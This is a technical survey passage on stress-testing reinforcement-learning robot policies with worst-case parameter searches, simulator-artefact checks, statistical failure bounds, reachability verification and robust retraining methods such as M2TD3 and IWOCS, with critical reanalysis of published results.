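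*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for a counterexample, from verification, which proves that none exists. Differential evolution can only falsify, so it can prove that a policy has a weakness by finding one bad setting, but a search that finds none does not prove robustness. Otomo and colleagues therefore went further than their evidence allows when they concluded that Humanoid was robust because their search found no drop in return.

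How strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that a policy has no failures depends on the search method. Lin and colleagues tried G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose tests, on a Mountain Car policy that fails about one random test in 1,800. In 19 of 20 runs, G-Model found no failure in 100,000 tests.

### Looking for a worse setting

The first check is to repeat the search from several random populations, which catches a search that has stopped in a local minimum. If each search has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the worst region, five independent searches all miss it only 3 per cent of the time, but at a 10 per cent chance they all miss it 59 per cent of the time. Agreement between searches therefore doesn't prove that they found the worst case. The engineer should compare the settings as well as the returns, because similar returns from very different settings suggest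 several failure regions or one flat region.

A single run can be badly misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested a lunar lander with a conventional controller in three runs of 100 random settings each. The closest violations in the three runs were at distances of 0.31, 0.03 and 0.24. Someone who had made only the first run would have overstated the controller's tolerance tenfold.

The engineer next runs random search with the same number of episodes to check whether differential evolution was needed. A differential evolution run with NP = 120, G = 30 and M = 100 scores 3,600 trials, so random search tests 3,600 uniformly drawn settings with 100 episodes each. The engineer then rescores the lowest-scoring setting from each method. If random search does as well, the weakness is still real, but many settings in the box probably share it.

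Ayabe and colleagues used the average over random settings for comparison, which is not enough because the lowest result from 3,600 random settings could be far below that average. Otomo and colleagues gave the methods equal time in their tests, but this does not ensure the same number of episodes. If falls end episodes early, a method that finds falls runs more episodes in the same time.

With one to three parameters, a grid can check the whole box at a fixed resolution. Tanabe and colleagues used 10 equally spaced values per parameter and 30 episodes per setting, which takes 30,000 episodes for three parameters. A fourth parameter would raise this to 300,000. A grid also shows where a policy is weak. In a pole-balancing task, policies trained with random pole masses averaged a return of 932 across the grid but 318 at their worst mass, because they did badly with light poles.

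A grid can still miss a narrow failure region. With 10 values per parameter, the spacing is a ninth of the range, so a region that covers 5 per cent of the range in each of three parameters has only about a 9 per cent chance of containing a grid point. Zhang and colleagues mapped two parameters on a finer 20-by-20 grid and found that performance often dropped abruptly under learned controllers but usually declined smoothly under conventional ones.

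### Testing the corners

When D is small, the engineer can also score every corner of the box. Ant's eight motor gains give 2⁸ = 256 corners. Scoring each one over 100 episodes takes 25,600 episodes, or 7 per cent of the 360,000 trial episodes in the run above. If any corner has a clearly lower return than the reported worst case, the search missed a worse case.

The minimum lies at a corner of the box if the return never falls and then rises as one parameter increases, whatever the fixed values of the others. Starting from the worst setting in the box, moving the first parameter to whichever end of its range has the lower return cannot raise the return. Repeating this for the other seven parameters leads to a corner with a return at least as low. A return that peaks near the nominal value and falls on both sides meets this condition.

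A policy can perform worse in the middle of a parameter's range than at either end. For example, a motor that is 20 per cent too strong might set off an oscillation in step with the robot's stride, while one that is 50 per cent too strong might not. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent passed a difficult test but failed an easier one. Their own Mountain Car policy also failed at parameter values inside the search bounds.

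It is unclear whether the torque changes reported for Ant at ε = 0.5 are the true worst case. Six of the eight are between +0.33 and +0.49, but those for the left front hip and ankle are −0.01 and +0.09. The engineer could hold the other six fixed and move these two to their limits in all four combinations. If the return stays the same, the two motors probably don't matter here. If it rises every time, the worst values for these motors probably lie inside the allowed range. If it falls for any combination, the search had not found the worst case. Testing three levels of every gain would settle more cases, but it needs 6,561 settings and 656,100 episodes.

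### Whether another controller could succeed

A failure is not evidence of a flaw in the policy if every controller would fail in the same setting. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every policy fails in one setting, all policies have the same worst-case score, which makes that score useless for comparing them. Its method therefore searches for the largest set of settings in which some policy can stay safe.

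The simplest test is to continue training a copy of the policy with δ fixed at δ̂. Suppose the original policy scores 700 on the altered body and the retrained copy scores 3,000. Then the altered body can walk, and the original policy's shortfall is at least 2,300. If the copy also fails, the setting may be impossible, or the training may have gone badly. A successful copy does not show that one policy could handle both the normal and altered bodies, since the original policy cannot observe leg length.

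Another controller can also show, without any training, that a failure was avoidable. In the cruise-control tests by Zhang and colleagues, the learned controller broke the safety requirement at 55 of 300 random settings and the conventional controller did so at one, so most of the learned controller's failures were avoidable. For a water tank, the learned controller failed at 90 settings and the conventional one at 108. These counts are little help in judging how many of the learned controller's failures were avoidable.

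Lin and colleagues counted a test as valid only if some sequence of actions could pass it. They published reference agents to confirm that every failed test in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car was solvable. This check matters most when the search also varies the starting state. For example, a car may start so close to an obstacle, and so fast, that no braking can prevent a collision.

### Simulator artefacts

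A low return can also come from a fault in the simulation. A 90 cm leg lengthened by 5 per cent reaches 4.5 cm lower, so if the program leaves the torso at its usual starting height, the foot may start inside the floor. The contact force can then throw the robot upwards before the policy has time to react. Thicker limbs can likewise start out overlapping each other. Azakami and colleagues report no check for overlapping parts.

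The first half-second of a recording, played slowly with the contact forces drawn in, usually shows the problem. The robot may jump or twitch before its first step. Later in the episode, a foot may sink into the floor, a limb may pass through another, or a part may suddenly speed up without a matching motor torque. The program can also log the deepest overlap in each episode and compare it with the unmodified robot's. If the fall disappears when the physics timestep is halved and the time between the policy's actions stays the same, the cause is probably numerical.

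Some settings make the program crash. Recording a crash as a return of zero may lead a search for low returns to the crashes, while dropping these episodes may hide a real problem. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a study of control rules for rolling metal slabs, reported excluding five episodes in which rules raised an error. Reporting crashes as a separate count is the safest choice.

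The same study shows why tracing a failure step by step is useful. Its best rule had to roll a slab down to 2 mm but got stuck at 5.400015 mm. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 15 nanometres too thick for the finishing pass. The rule instead output a 0.5 mm reduction, which the simulator ignored, and this repeated until the episode ended. A rounding tolerance would fix this failure, and more training would be wasted.

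### Finding the cause

To find out which changes matter, the engineer can reset one component of δ̂ to zero at a time, keep the others, and rescore. For the walker's seven lengths, this takes 7,000 episodes at 1,000 per setting. If the return is 700 at δ̂ and resetting the right thigh's length raises it to 3,500, the fall depends on the change to that thigh. If resetting a foot's length leaves the return at 700, the fall does not require the change to that foot.

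Resetting one component at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the failure. Suppose a long right thigh or a long right lower leg is enough to trip the walker. Resetting only one of them doesn't prevent the fall, but resetting both does. The program can avoid this mistake by leaving a component at zero if the walker still falls without it, then testing the others the same way until every remaining change is necessary for the fall. This gives a simpler fault that is easier to explain and build. A different order of resets may lead to a different fault, so it is worth trying more than one.

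*RoboLab* (2026) instead runs a policy under many conditions and trains a neural network to estimate which scene parameters, such as object distance or camera position, are most strongly linked to failure. This analysis covers the whole range of conditions but finds only correlations, so a reset test is still more direct evidence about a particular failure.

### Other policies, simulators and robots

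The engineer should also test δ̂ on policies trained from other random seeds. Each of these policies needs its own search, because it may walk well at δ̂ and fail somewhere else. On each of three tasks, Lin and colleagues tested three policies trained with different algorithms. Within a task, the failures formed similar clusters across policies, which suggests that the task causes some weaknesses. They also found scattered failures outside the clusters.

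Testing δ̂ in a second simulator with a different contact model can expose artefacts of the first. A fall at δ̂ is informative only if the policy can make the unmodified robot walk in the second simulator. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reports moving its controllers to another simulator and to real robots without retraining or randomisation during training, so such transfer is possible. If the failure at δ̂ disappears, a short search nearby is worthwhile, because the edge of the failure region may only have moved.

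On hardware, an engineer can change motor gains in software and add mass by bolting on weights, but changing a limb's length requires new parts. The robot should hang from a slack safety line. The test should start at a quarter of δ̂ and increase all components together. If the simulator predicts that the robot will start to fall at 60 per cent of δ̂, and the real robot does so at about that point, this is much stronger evidence that the worst case is real than a single fall at the full δ̂.

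### What random tests can establish

Random tests answer a different question, which is how often the policy fails when the settings follow a given distribution. If its failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

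With no failures in 1,000 tests, the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent, provided each test uses a new random setting and a new episode. The 360,000 episodes of a differential evolution run do not count as tests, because the search chose their settings using earlier results.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tests sampled. If a factory's errors cluster in a corner of the box where the policy fails, the real failure rate will be much higher.

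If some tests fail, the rule no longer applies and the engineer needs an exact binomial bound. *CORE-RL* uses one and corrects it for testing nine settings, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of settings tested. At one setting, its policy failed in 19.99 per cent of 10,000 episodes, and the corrected upper bound on the failure rate was 20.92 per cent. The bounds do not cover settings between the nine tested.

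### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to rule out failures altogether. A common method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next. It then repeats this for each later time step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory can become unsafe within the time covered.

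The sets also contain states that the system can never reach. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a certified controller is safe under the modelled dynamics, but one that fails certification may also be safe. They certified controllers for cruise control, docking and driving a simple car. They note that no algorithm can always compute the exact reachable set for general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A walker whose feet strike the ground is one such mixed system.

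Controller size also limits reachability analysis. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons. Its method leaves a planner with millions of neurons unverified and adds a small tracking controller that can be verified.

A large number of state variables is less of an obstacle than it was. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) bounded the motion of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables over two simulated seconds. Their position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Longer periods were harder to bound tightly. When they analysed a single quadrotor with a neural controller over a period five times as long as usual, the median volume of the computed sets was 18.6 times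 that of the sampled sets, excluding the many cases where the volume became infinite. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2. Where they learned the equations of motion from data, the guarantee applies to the learned equations and may not hold for the real system.

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot together with a certificate that its nearby motions converge, and tested the policy on hardware. The certificate applies to the simulated robot and assumes smooth equations of motion, a strong assumption when feet hit the ground. It certifies stability but gives no lower bound on the return.

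In principle, reachability analysis could prove that no setting in the box causes a failure, by treating each component of δ as a state variable that never changes. None of these works does this for a walking robot over a 1,000-step episode, so for such robots the practical evidence is still a search that found no failure and a bound from random tests.

### What a report must state

- The policy's training algorithm, the number of policies tested, and the simulator's version and timestep.
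- Every parameter's nominal value and range, with the reason for the range.
- The score that the search minimised, the definition of a failure, and the treatment of crashed episodes.
- The search variant, NP, F, CR, G, M, the rule for candidates outside the box, and the total number of episodes.
- The number of independent searches and the lowest return from each.
- The full vector δ̂, and the returns at δ̂ and at δ = 0 from fresh episodes, with standard errors.
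- The lowest return from random search with the same number of episodes, and from the corners or a grid where D allows it.
- Whether any controller succeeded at δ̂.
- The checks for artefacts, and the return after resetting each component.
- The other policies, simulators and robots on which the failure did or did not occur.
- For any claim about a failure rate, the sampled distribution, the number of tests and failures, and the confidence bound.

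## Using the results to compare and retrain policies

An engineer can use worst-case searches to choose between policies or to find environment settings for further training. Both uses are harder than testing one policy, because each policy has its own worst setting and further training can change it.

### Offline and online policies

Ayabe and colleagues (2024) used differential evolution to compare policies trained on fixed recordings (offline) with policies trained by trial and error in the simulator (online). The offline algorithms were BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, and the online algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The offline algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded actions because they cannot correct an overestimate of another action's value by trying it.

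Each policy had its own search over motor torques, with the bound ε set to 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. The table shows the return averaged over the three algorithms in each group, with 1,000 episodes per policy and condition. The offline policies here learned from recordings of an expert policy.

| Robot | Training | Unperturbed | Random torques | Worst torques found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
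| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |

On HalfCheetah, someone who had tested only random torques would have chosen the offline policies, but the search reversed the ranking. On Ant, the online policies were ahead in every column, and the search widened their lead from about 1,100 to 2,700.

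Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to offline training itself, but their own tests with other recordings make this doubtful. The "medium" recordings come from a less well-trained policy, and the "medium-expert" set combines them with the expert ones.

| Training data | HalfCheetah, unperturbed | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, unperturbed | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 10,814 | 595 | 4,467 | −1,280 |
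| Medium-expert recordings | 9,756 | 1,817 | 4,323 | 1,459 |
| Medium recordings | 5,536 | 3,281 | 3,980 | 1,711 |
| Online training | 7,187 | 4,180 | 5,641 | 1,427 |

The offline policies trained on medium recordings lost 41 per cent of their return on HalfCheetah, while the online policies lost 42 per cent. On Ant, these offline policies had a higher worst return than the online policies. Offline training alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

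A better explanation, which Ayabe and colleagues also give, is that the expert recordings cover too few states and actions. When they sorted the data into 100 clusters, the medium recordings were spread more evenly than the expert ones on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper. The medium-expert results support this explanation, because the worst returns rose a lot while the unperturbed returns fell only slightly, but that dataset is also twice as large, which could also have contributed. The medium results are harder to interpret because those policies' unperturbed returns on HalfCheetah are only half as high, and a slower gait may tolerate wrong torques better.

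On Hopper, the printed averages for the medium-expert set do not match the individual results. The three policies scored 1,581, 1,706 and 790 under random torques and 453, 500 and 432 under the worst ones. These scores average 1,359 and 462, but the table lists 1,262 and 700. With the corrected figure, the return under the worst torques is highest with medium recordings (649), followed by medium-expert (462) and expert (376), whereas the printed 700 would put medium-expert first.

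### Making the ranking fair

Each policy needs its own search, but if a search does badly on one policy, that policy ranks too high.

Scoring every policy at the settings found for the others is a quick check on the searches. For six policies and six settings, this takes 36,000 episodes at 1,000 per pair, a tenth of the 360,000 in one Ant search. If a policy does worse at another policy's setting than at its own, its search missed a worse setting, and the comparison should use the lower return. Any remaining effort should go into more searches against the apparent winner, because a missed weakness in that policy would change the conclusion.

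In research on attacks that falsify a policy's observations, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that attacker settings that work against one defence often fail against others, so it tested each policy against 2,328 trained attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some earlier work used as few as 30. To save computation, it first tested its candidate policies against 40 attackers, discarded the weak policies, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. This selection can overstate the reported policy's robustness, since the policy may have won partly because the attackers happened to do badly against it. Retesting it against a new set of attackers would correct for this.

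Different starting returns also complicate the ranking. On HalfCheetah, the TD3+BC policy trained on expert recordings fell from 11,713 to 1,227 under the worst torques, while the PPO policy fell only from 6,822 to 5,985. But TD3+BC earned more under random torques, at 9,034 against 6,579. Which policy is better depends on how likely the bad setting is and how bad a failure would be. A percentage loss alone doesn't show this trade-off, and it stops making sense when returns go below zero, as they did on Ant. Reporting the starting, random and worst-case returns is clearer.

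A large ε can also hide differences between policies. On Hopper at ε = 0.3, all six policies in the first table ended with returns between 282 and 487, which left little difference to rank them by. A smaller ε might have separated them. For the offline Ant policies trained on expert recordings, the average worst return was 1,689 at ε = 0.3 and −1,280 at ε = 0.5. This is another reason to report results for several values of ε.

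When each policy has several returns from different searches or attackers, averaging them can hide failures. In one example from *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, an agent with catastrophic failures scored better on both the mean and the median than one without any. The paper instead uses conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of results. With 20 searches per policy and α = 0.1, this would be the average of the two lowest returns.

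### Why perturbing the recordings failed

Ayabe and colleagues also tried using the perturbations for training. They multiplied every action in the expert recordings by 1 + δ, with δ from differential evolution, and trained new offline policies on the edited data. The new policies were much worse, even on unperturbed robots. The average return fell from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah, from 4,467 to 1,069 on Ant and from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper. Under the worst torques at ε = 0.3, it fell from 595 to 21 on HalfCheetah and from 1,689 to 233 on Ant.

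The edit changed the actions but kept the recorded rewards and next states, so training on the edited data trains the policy to add to the fault instead of compensating for it. For example, if a signal of 0.6 made a leg move well and δ = 0.3, the edited recording pairs a signal of 0.78 with the same good movement, and the policy learns to send 0.78. On a normal robot, this is 30 per cent too much. On a robot with the fault, the motor receives 0.78 × 1.3, or 1.01. The policy should have sent 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 0.46, so that the motor received 0.6.

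Random perturbations did less damage, probably because increases and decreases mostly cancel out. The unperturbed return barely changed on Hopper and Ant, and Ant's worst return rose from 1,689 to 2,036. On HalfCheetah, the unperturbed average fell to 8,687, almost entirely because of the IQL policy.

Dividing the recorded actions by 1 + δ would give correct data for a robot with that fault, since a signal of 0.46 would then produce the recorded movement. But the policy cannot observe the fault, so the data would contain two different correct signals for the same state. The recordings would also lack examples of a faulty robot recovering from a stumble. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that the policy has to be trained under the perturbations in the simulator.

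### Fine-tuning on precomputed faults

In their 2025 follow-up, revised in 2026, Ayabe and colleagues trained a policy in three stages. They first trained it on expert recordings with TD3+BC for 5 million steps. They then ran differential evolution against it to collect a set of harmful torque changes. Finally, they continued training it in the simulator with TD3, applying these changes with probability q per episode. They removed the penalty for departing from the recorded actions; keeping it slowed learning.

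Computing the perturbations in advance saves many simulation steps. With the earlier study's settings, one Ant search takes up to 360 million steps, while the basic fine-tuning took 1 million.

The table gives scores for the unperturbed robot before the slash and for the robot with perturbations from differential evolution after it. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Each score is the average of five training runs.

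| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Fine-tuned without perturbations | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned on random torques | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned on DE torques, fixed q | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |
| Fine-tuned on DE torques, adaptive q, 3 million steps | 97.5 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 75.1 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

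With q fixed at 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant, training on DE torques gave much better scores under those torques. Without perturbations, it lowered Hopper's score by 27 points and HalfCheetah's by 7, but raised Ant's by 10. Training on random torques gave better scores under random torques on all three robots, so the best choice depends on the faults the engineer expects. Training from scratch under DE torques reached only 57.0 for Hopper, 27.6 for HalfCheetah and 24.0 for Ant in the DE test.

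Ayabe and colleagues also tried changing q during training. The linear schedule raises it steadily. The adaptive schedule evaluates the policy at intervals and sets

$$q\leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(q+\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\,0,\,1\big)$$

where R̄ₙ is the smoothed score at evaluation n and η controls the size of the change. Perturbations become more frequent when the score rises and less frequent when it falls. Without clipping, the changes add up to η(R̄ₙ − R̄₀), so q depends only on how far the score has risen since the start. The evaluation itself applies perturbations with probability q, so a large increase in q tends to lower the next score and slow further increases.

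After 3 million steps, the adaptive and linear schedules differed by less than 3 points in the DE test on every robot. On unperturbed robots, the adaptive schedule was ahead by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. The Hopper lead is unreliable, because the adaptive schedule scored 100.2, 75.0 and 97.5 there after 1, 2 and 3 million steps, and the linear schedule was ahead at 2 million. The last two rows of the table are not a fair comparison, because the adaptive policies trained three times as long. After 1 million steps, the adaptive schedule beat the fixed one by 4 to 8 points in the DE test.

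Hopper's unperturbed score also fell with other algorithms. When Ayabe and colleagues pretrained with IQL and fine-tuned with SAC, it fell from 107.6 to 73.6, while the score in the DE test rose from 15.8 to 66.9.

### Stale perturbations

Ayabe and colleagues did not run differential evolution against the fine-tuned policies, so these scores do not give those policies' worst case. They describe the test perturbations as newly generated and independent of the training set, but in the appendix, where they repeat the scores, they specify that the perturbations come from the pretrained model. A new search against the pretrained policy mostly finds the same weaknesses again.

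Suppose δ̂ is the true worst setting for the old policy π, and π′ is the retrained policy. Then

$$J(\pi',\hat\delta)-J(\pi,\hat\delta)\ \ge\ \min_{\delta}J(\pi',\delta)-\min_{\delta}J(\pi,\delta)$$

The left side is the improvement at the old setting, and the right side is the improvement in the worst case. The left side is at least as large because the two subtracted terms are equal and the return of π′ at δ̂ cannot be below its minimum. For example, a policy might earn 300 when its left motors are too strong and 600 when its right motors are too strong. Retraining on the first fault raises the return there to 3,500 but leaves the return on the second at 600. The return at the old setting has then risen by 3,200, but the worst-case return has risen by only 300.

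Fine-tuning without perturbations raised the score in the DE test from 12.1 to 41.0 on HalfCheetah and from −21.0 to 32.9 on Ant. The extra training may have made the policies more robust, but it may also have changed their gaits in a way that made the old settings less harmful. A new search would help distinguish these explanations.

The second result comes from a test with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of the critic, a network trained to predict the return, to pick a new torque change at every step. On Ant, fine-tuning on constant DE torques with the adaptive schedule made the policy worse against these varying faults, lowering its score from 72.1 to 49.6.

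PGD was also a weak attack on the original Ant policy. An attacker that can change the torques at every step could hold the constant setting that gave −21.0, but PGD only reduced the score to 72.1. Because Ayabe and colleagues computed the PGD perturbations against the pretrained model too, neither test shows how badly the fine-tuned policy can fail. Finding out requires repeating the search against the new policy with the same budget and including the old worst settings in the first population.

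### Search, retrain and search again

If the new search finds another bad setting, the engineer can retrain and search again. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* turns this into an algorithm called incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), with CMA-ES or a grid as the search method:

1. Train a policy in one world, together with a value function that predicts the return for each state and action.
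2. Search for the world in which the current policy earns least.
3. Stop if the return there is close to the one that the value functions predict.
4. Otherwise, train a separate policy and value function for that world and add them to the collection.
5. Build a new policy from the whole collection and go back to step 2.

The combined policy judges each action by its lowest predicted return in any of the stored worlds:

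$$\pi_i(s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{j\le i}Q_j(s,a)$$

Here Q_j is the value function for world j. If action A has an estimated value of 3,000 in the normal world and 500 in an altered one, while action B has estimated values of 2,500 and 2,000, the policy chooses B. Each round of training is ordinary reinforcement learning in a fixed world.

The version for robots also learns a model of each stored world. It ignores a world's value function if that world's model fails to predict the robot's last movement. If no model fits, it uses a policy trained with domain randomisation. The combined policy can therefore adapt to some extent to the body it is controlling.

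IWOCS was tested on 11 tasks with two or three varying parameters, such as mass and friction, using ten random seeds. It used the same total number of training steps as its competitors. On a scale where an ordinary policy scores 0 and the max-min method M2TD3 scores 1, its worst-case score averaged 2.04 with the grid and 1.88 with CMA-ES, while domain randomisation averaged 0.70. Much of this lead comes from two Hopper tasks with scores between 4.6 and 6.5, and the medians are only 1.18 and 1.12. On Ant with two parameters, the CMA-ES version scored −0.27, worse than the ordinary policy.

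The results for a humanoid that has to stand up show a weakness in the stopping rule. In all ten runs, the first search found the same worst setting, with a return of 56,700. In six runs, retraining then raised the worst return to between 68,800 and 74,600. In the other four, the second search found the same setting with the same return, and the loop stopped without any gain. When a search returns to a setting that was already used for training, the engineer should check whether that training worked before ending the loop.

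Keeping the earlier settings is also important. Tanabe and colleagues explain why with the function y² − x² + αxy, where one player chooses x to maximise it and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns choosing their best replies, y becomes −αx/2 and x becomes αy/2. With α = 3, starting at x = 1 leads to y = −1.5, then x = −2.25, and the values continue to grow in magnitude. Similarly, a policy retrained only on the latest worst setting can get worse at the earlier ones.

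Each round of retraining can train a single policy on a mixture of the normal robot, random settings and every bad setting differential evolution has found so far. Several recent systems use parts of this process. *F4R* (2026) tests each updated robot policy on its previous failures and on new configurations, then uses any remaining or new failures in the next round. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), which studies navigation agents, keeps only environments that are hard for the current policy but still solvable. It also targets one weakness per round so that the cause of any improvement is clear. *HORIZON* (2026) widens the ranges of physical parameters in stages and can return to a saved policy if a stage goes wrong.

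### Max-min training and domain randomisation

Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, searches for the worst setting while training the policy. Its critic takes the environment parameters as input along with the state and action, so the program can compute how the predicted return changes with each parameter without differentiating the simulator. Each update adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return and the estimated worst setting to lower it.

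The prediction can have several minima, so M2TD3 normally keeps five candidate settings. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In a pole-balancing task, the worst return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on 19 tasks. M2TD3 had the higher worst return on 13 of them, and domain randomisation had the higher average return on 13. On Ant with two parameters, M2TD3 had a worst return of 4,130 and an average of 5,440, compared with 1,640 and 6,320 for domain randomisation. Where domain randomisation also had the higher worst return, Tanabe and colleagues suggest that unstable worst-case training may be the reason.

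M2TD3 avoids separate searches, but its estimate of the worst setting is limited by the accuracy of its critic. A search-and-retrain loop uses returns from the simulator and can start from an existing policy, but it needs a new search in every round.

Domain randomisation is the simplest of the three, but it may miss rare failures. If one random body in 10,000 makes the walker fall, a training run of 5,000 episodes has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such body. Once a search has found such a body, the engineer can use it in a tenth of the episodes, which gives the policy 500 chances to learn from it.

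Randomising more widely does not always help. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy trained on widely varying dynamics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, and so move too cautiously on the normal robot. Moderate ranges can work well. *GzDRL* (2026) varied mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent for a drone balancing a pole. Over 1,000 randomised episodes, its policy averaged 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained with fixed values, although its return during training was slightly lower, at 398 against 428. These figures are averages, so they do not show whether the worst case improved.

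*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of the perturbations during training so that the task stays solvable. This preserved performance in the unperturbed environment and gave better robustness than a fixed or randomly chosen strength. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains in one fixed environment and uses a generative model to produce difficult but plausible trajectories. It beat both domain randomisation and M2TD3 in most of its test environments when the physics changed.

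*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 perturbations, with five training seeds each. The robust algorithms' average lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest of four perturbation levels to 5.1 at the most severe. Domain randomisation combined with SAC did best against changes in physics. Methods did not reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for. The comparison did not include M2TD3. It tested every policy under the same perturbations, which allows a comparison under equal conditions, but it did not search for each policy's own worst case.

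Chen and colleagues also found that a policy with a high return can still have other problems. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation and a method designed for safety both reached 99.6 per cent on the performance measure. The safety method kept joint-range violations within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. After retraining for a better worst-case return, an engineer should therefore also check joint limits and other safety margins.
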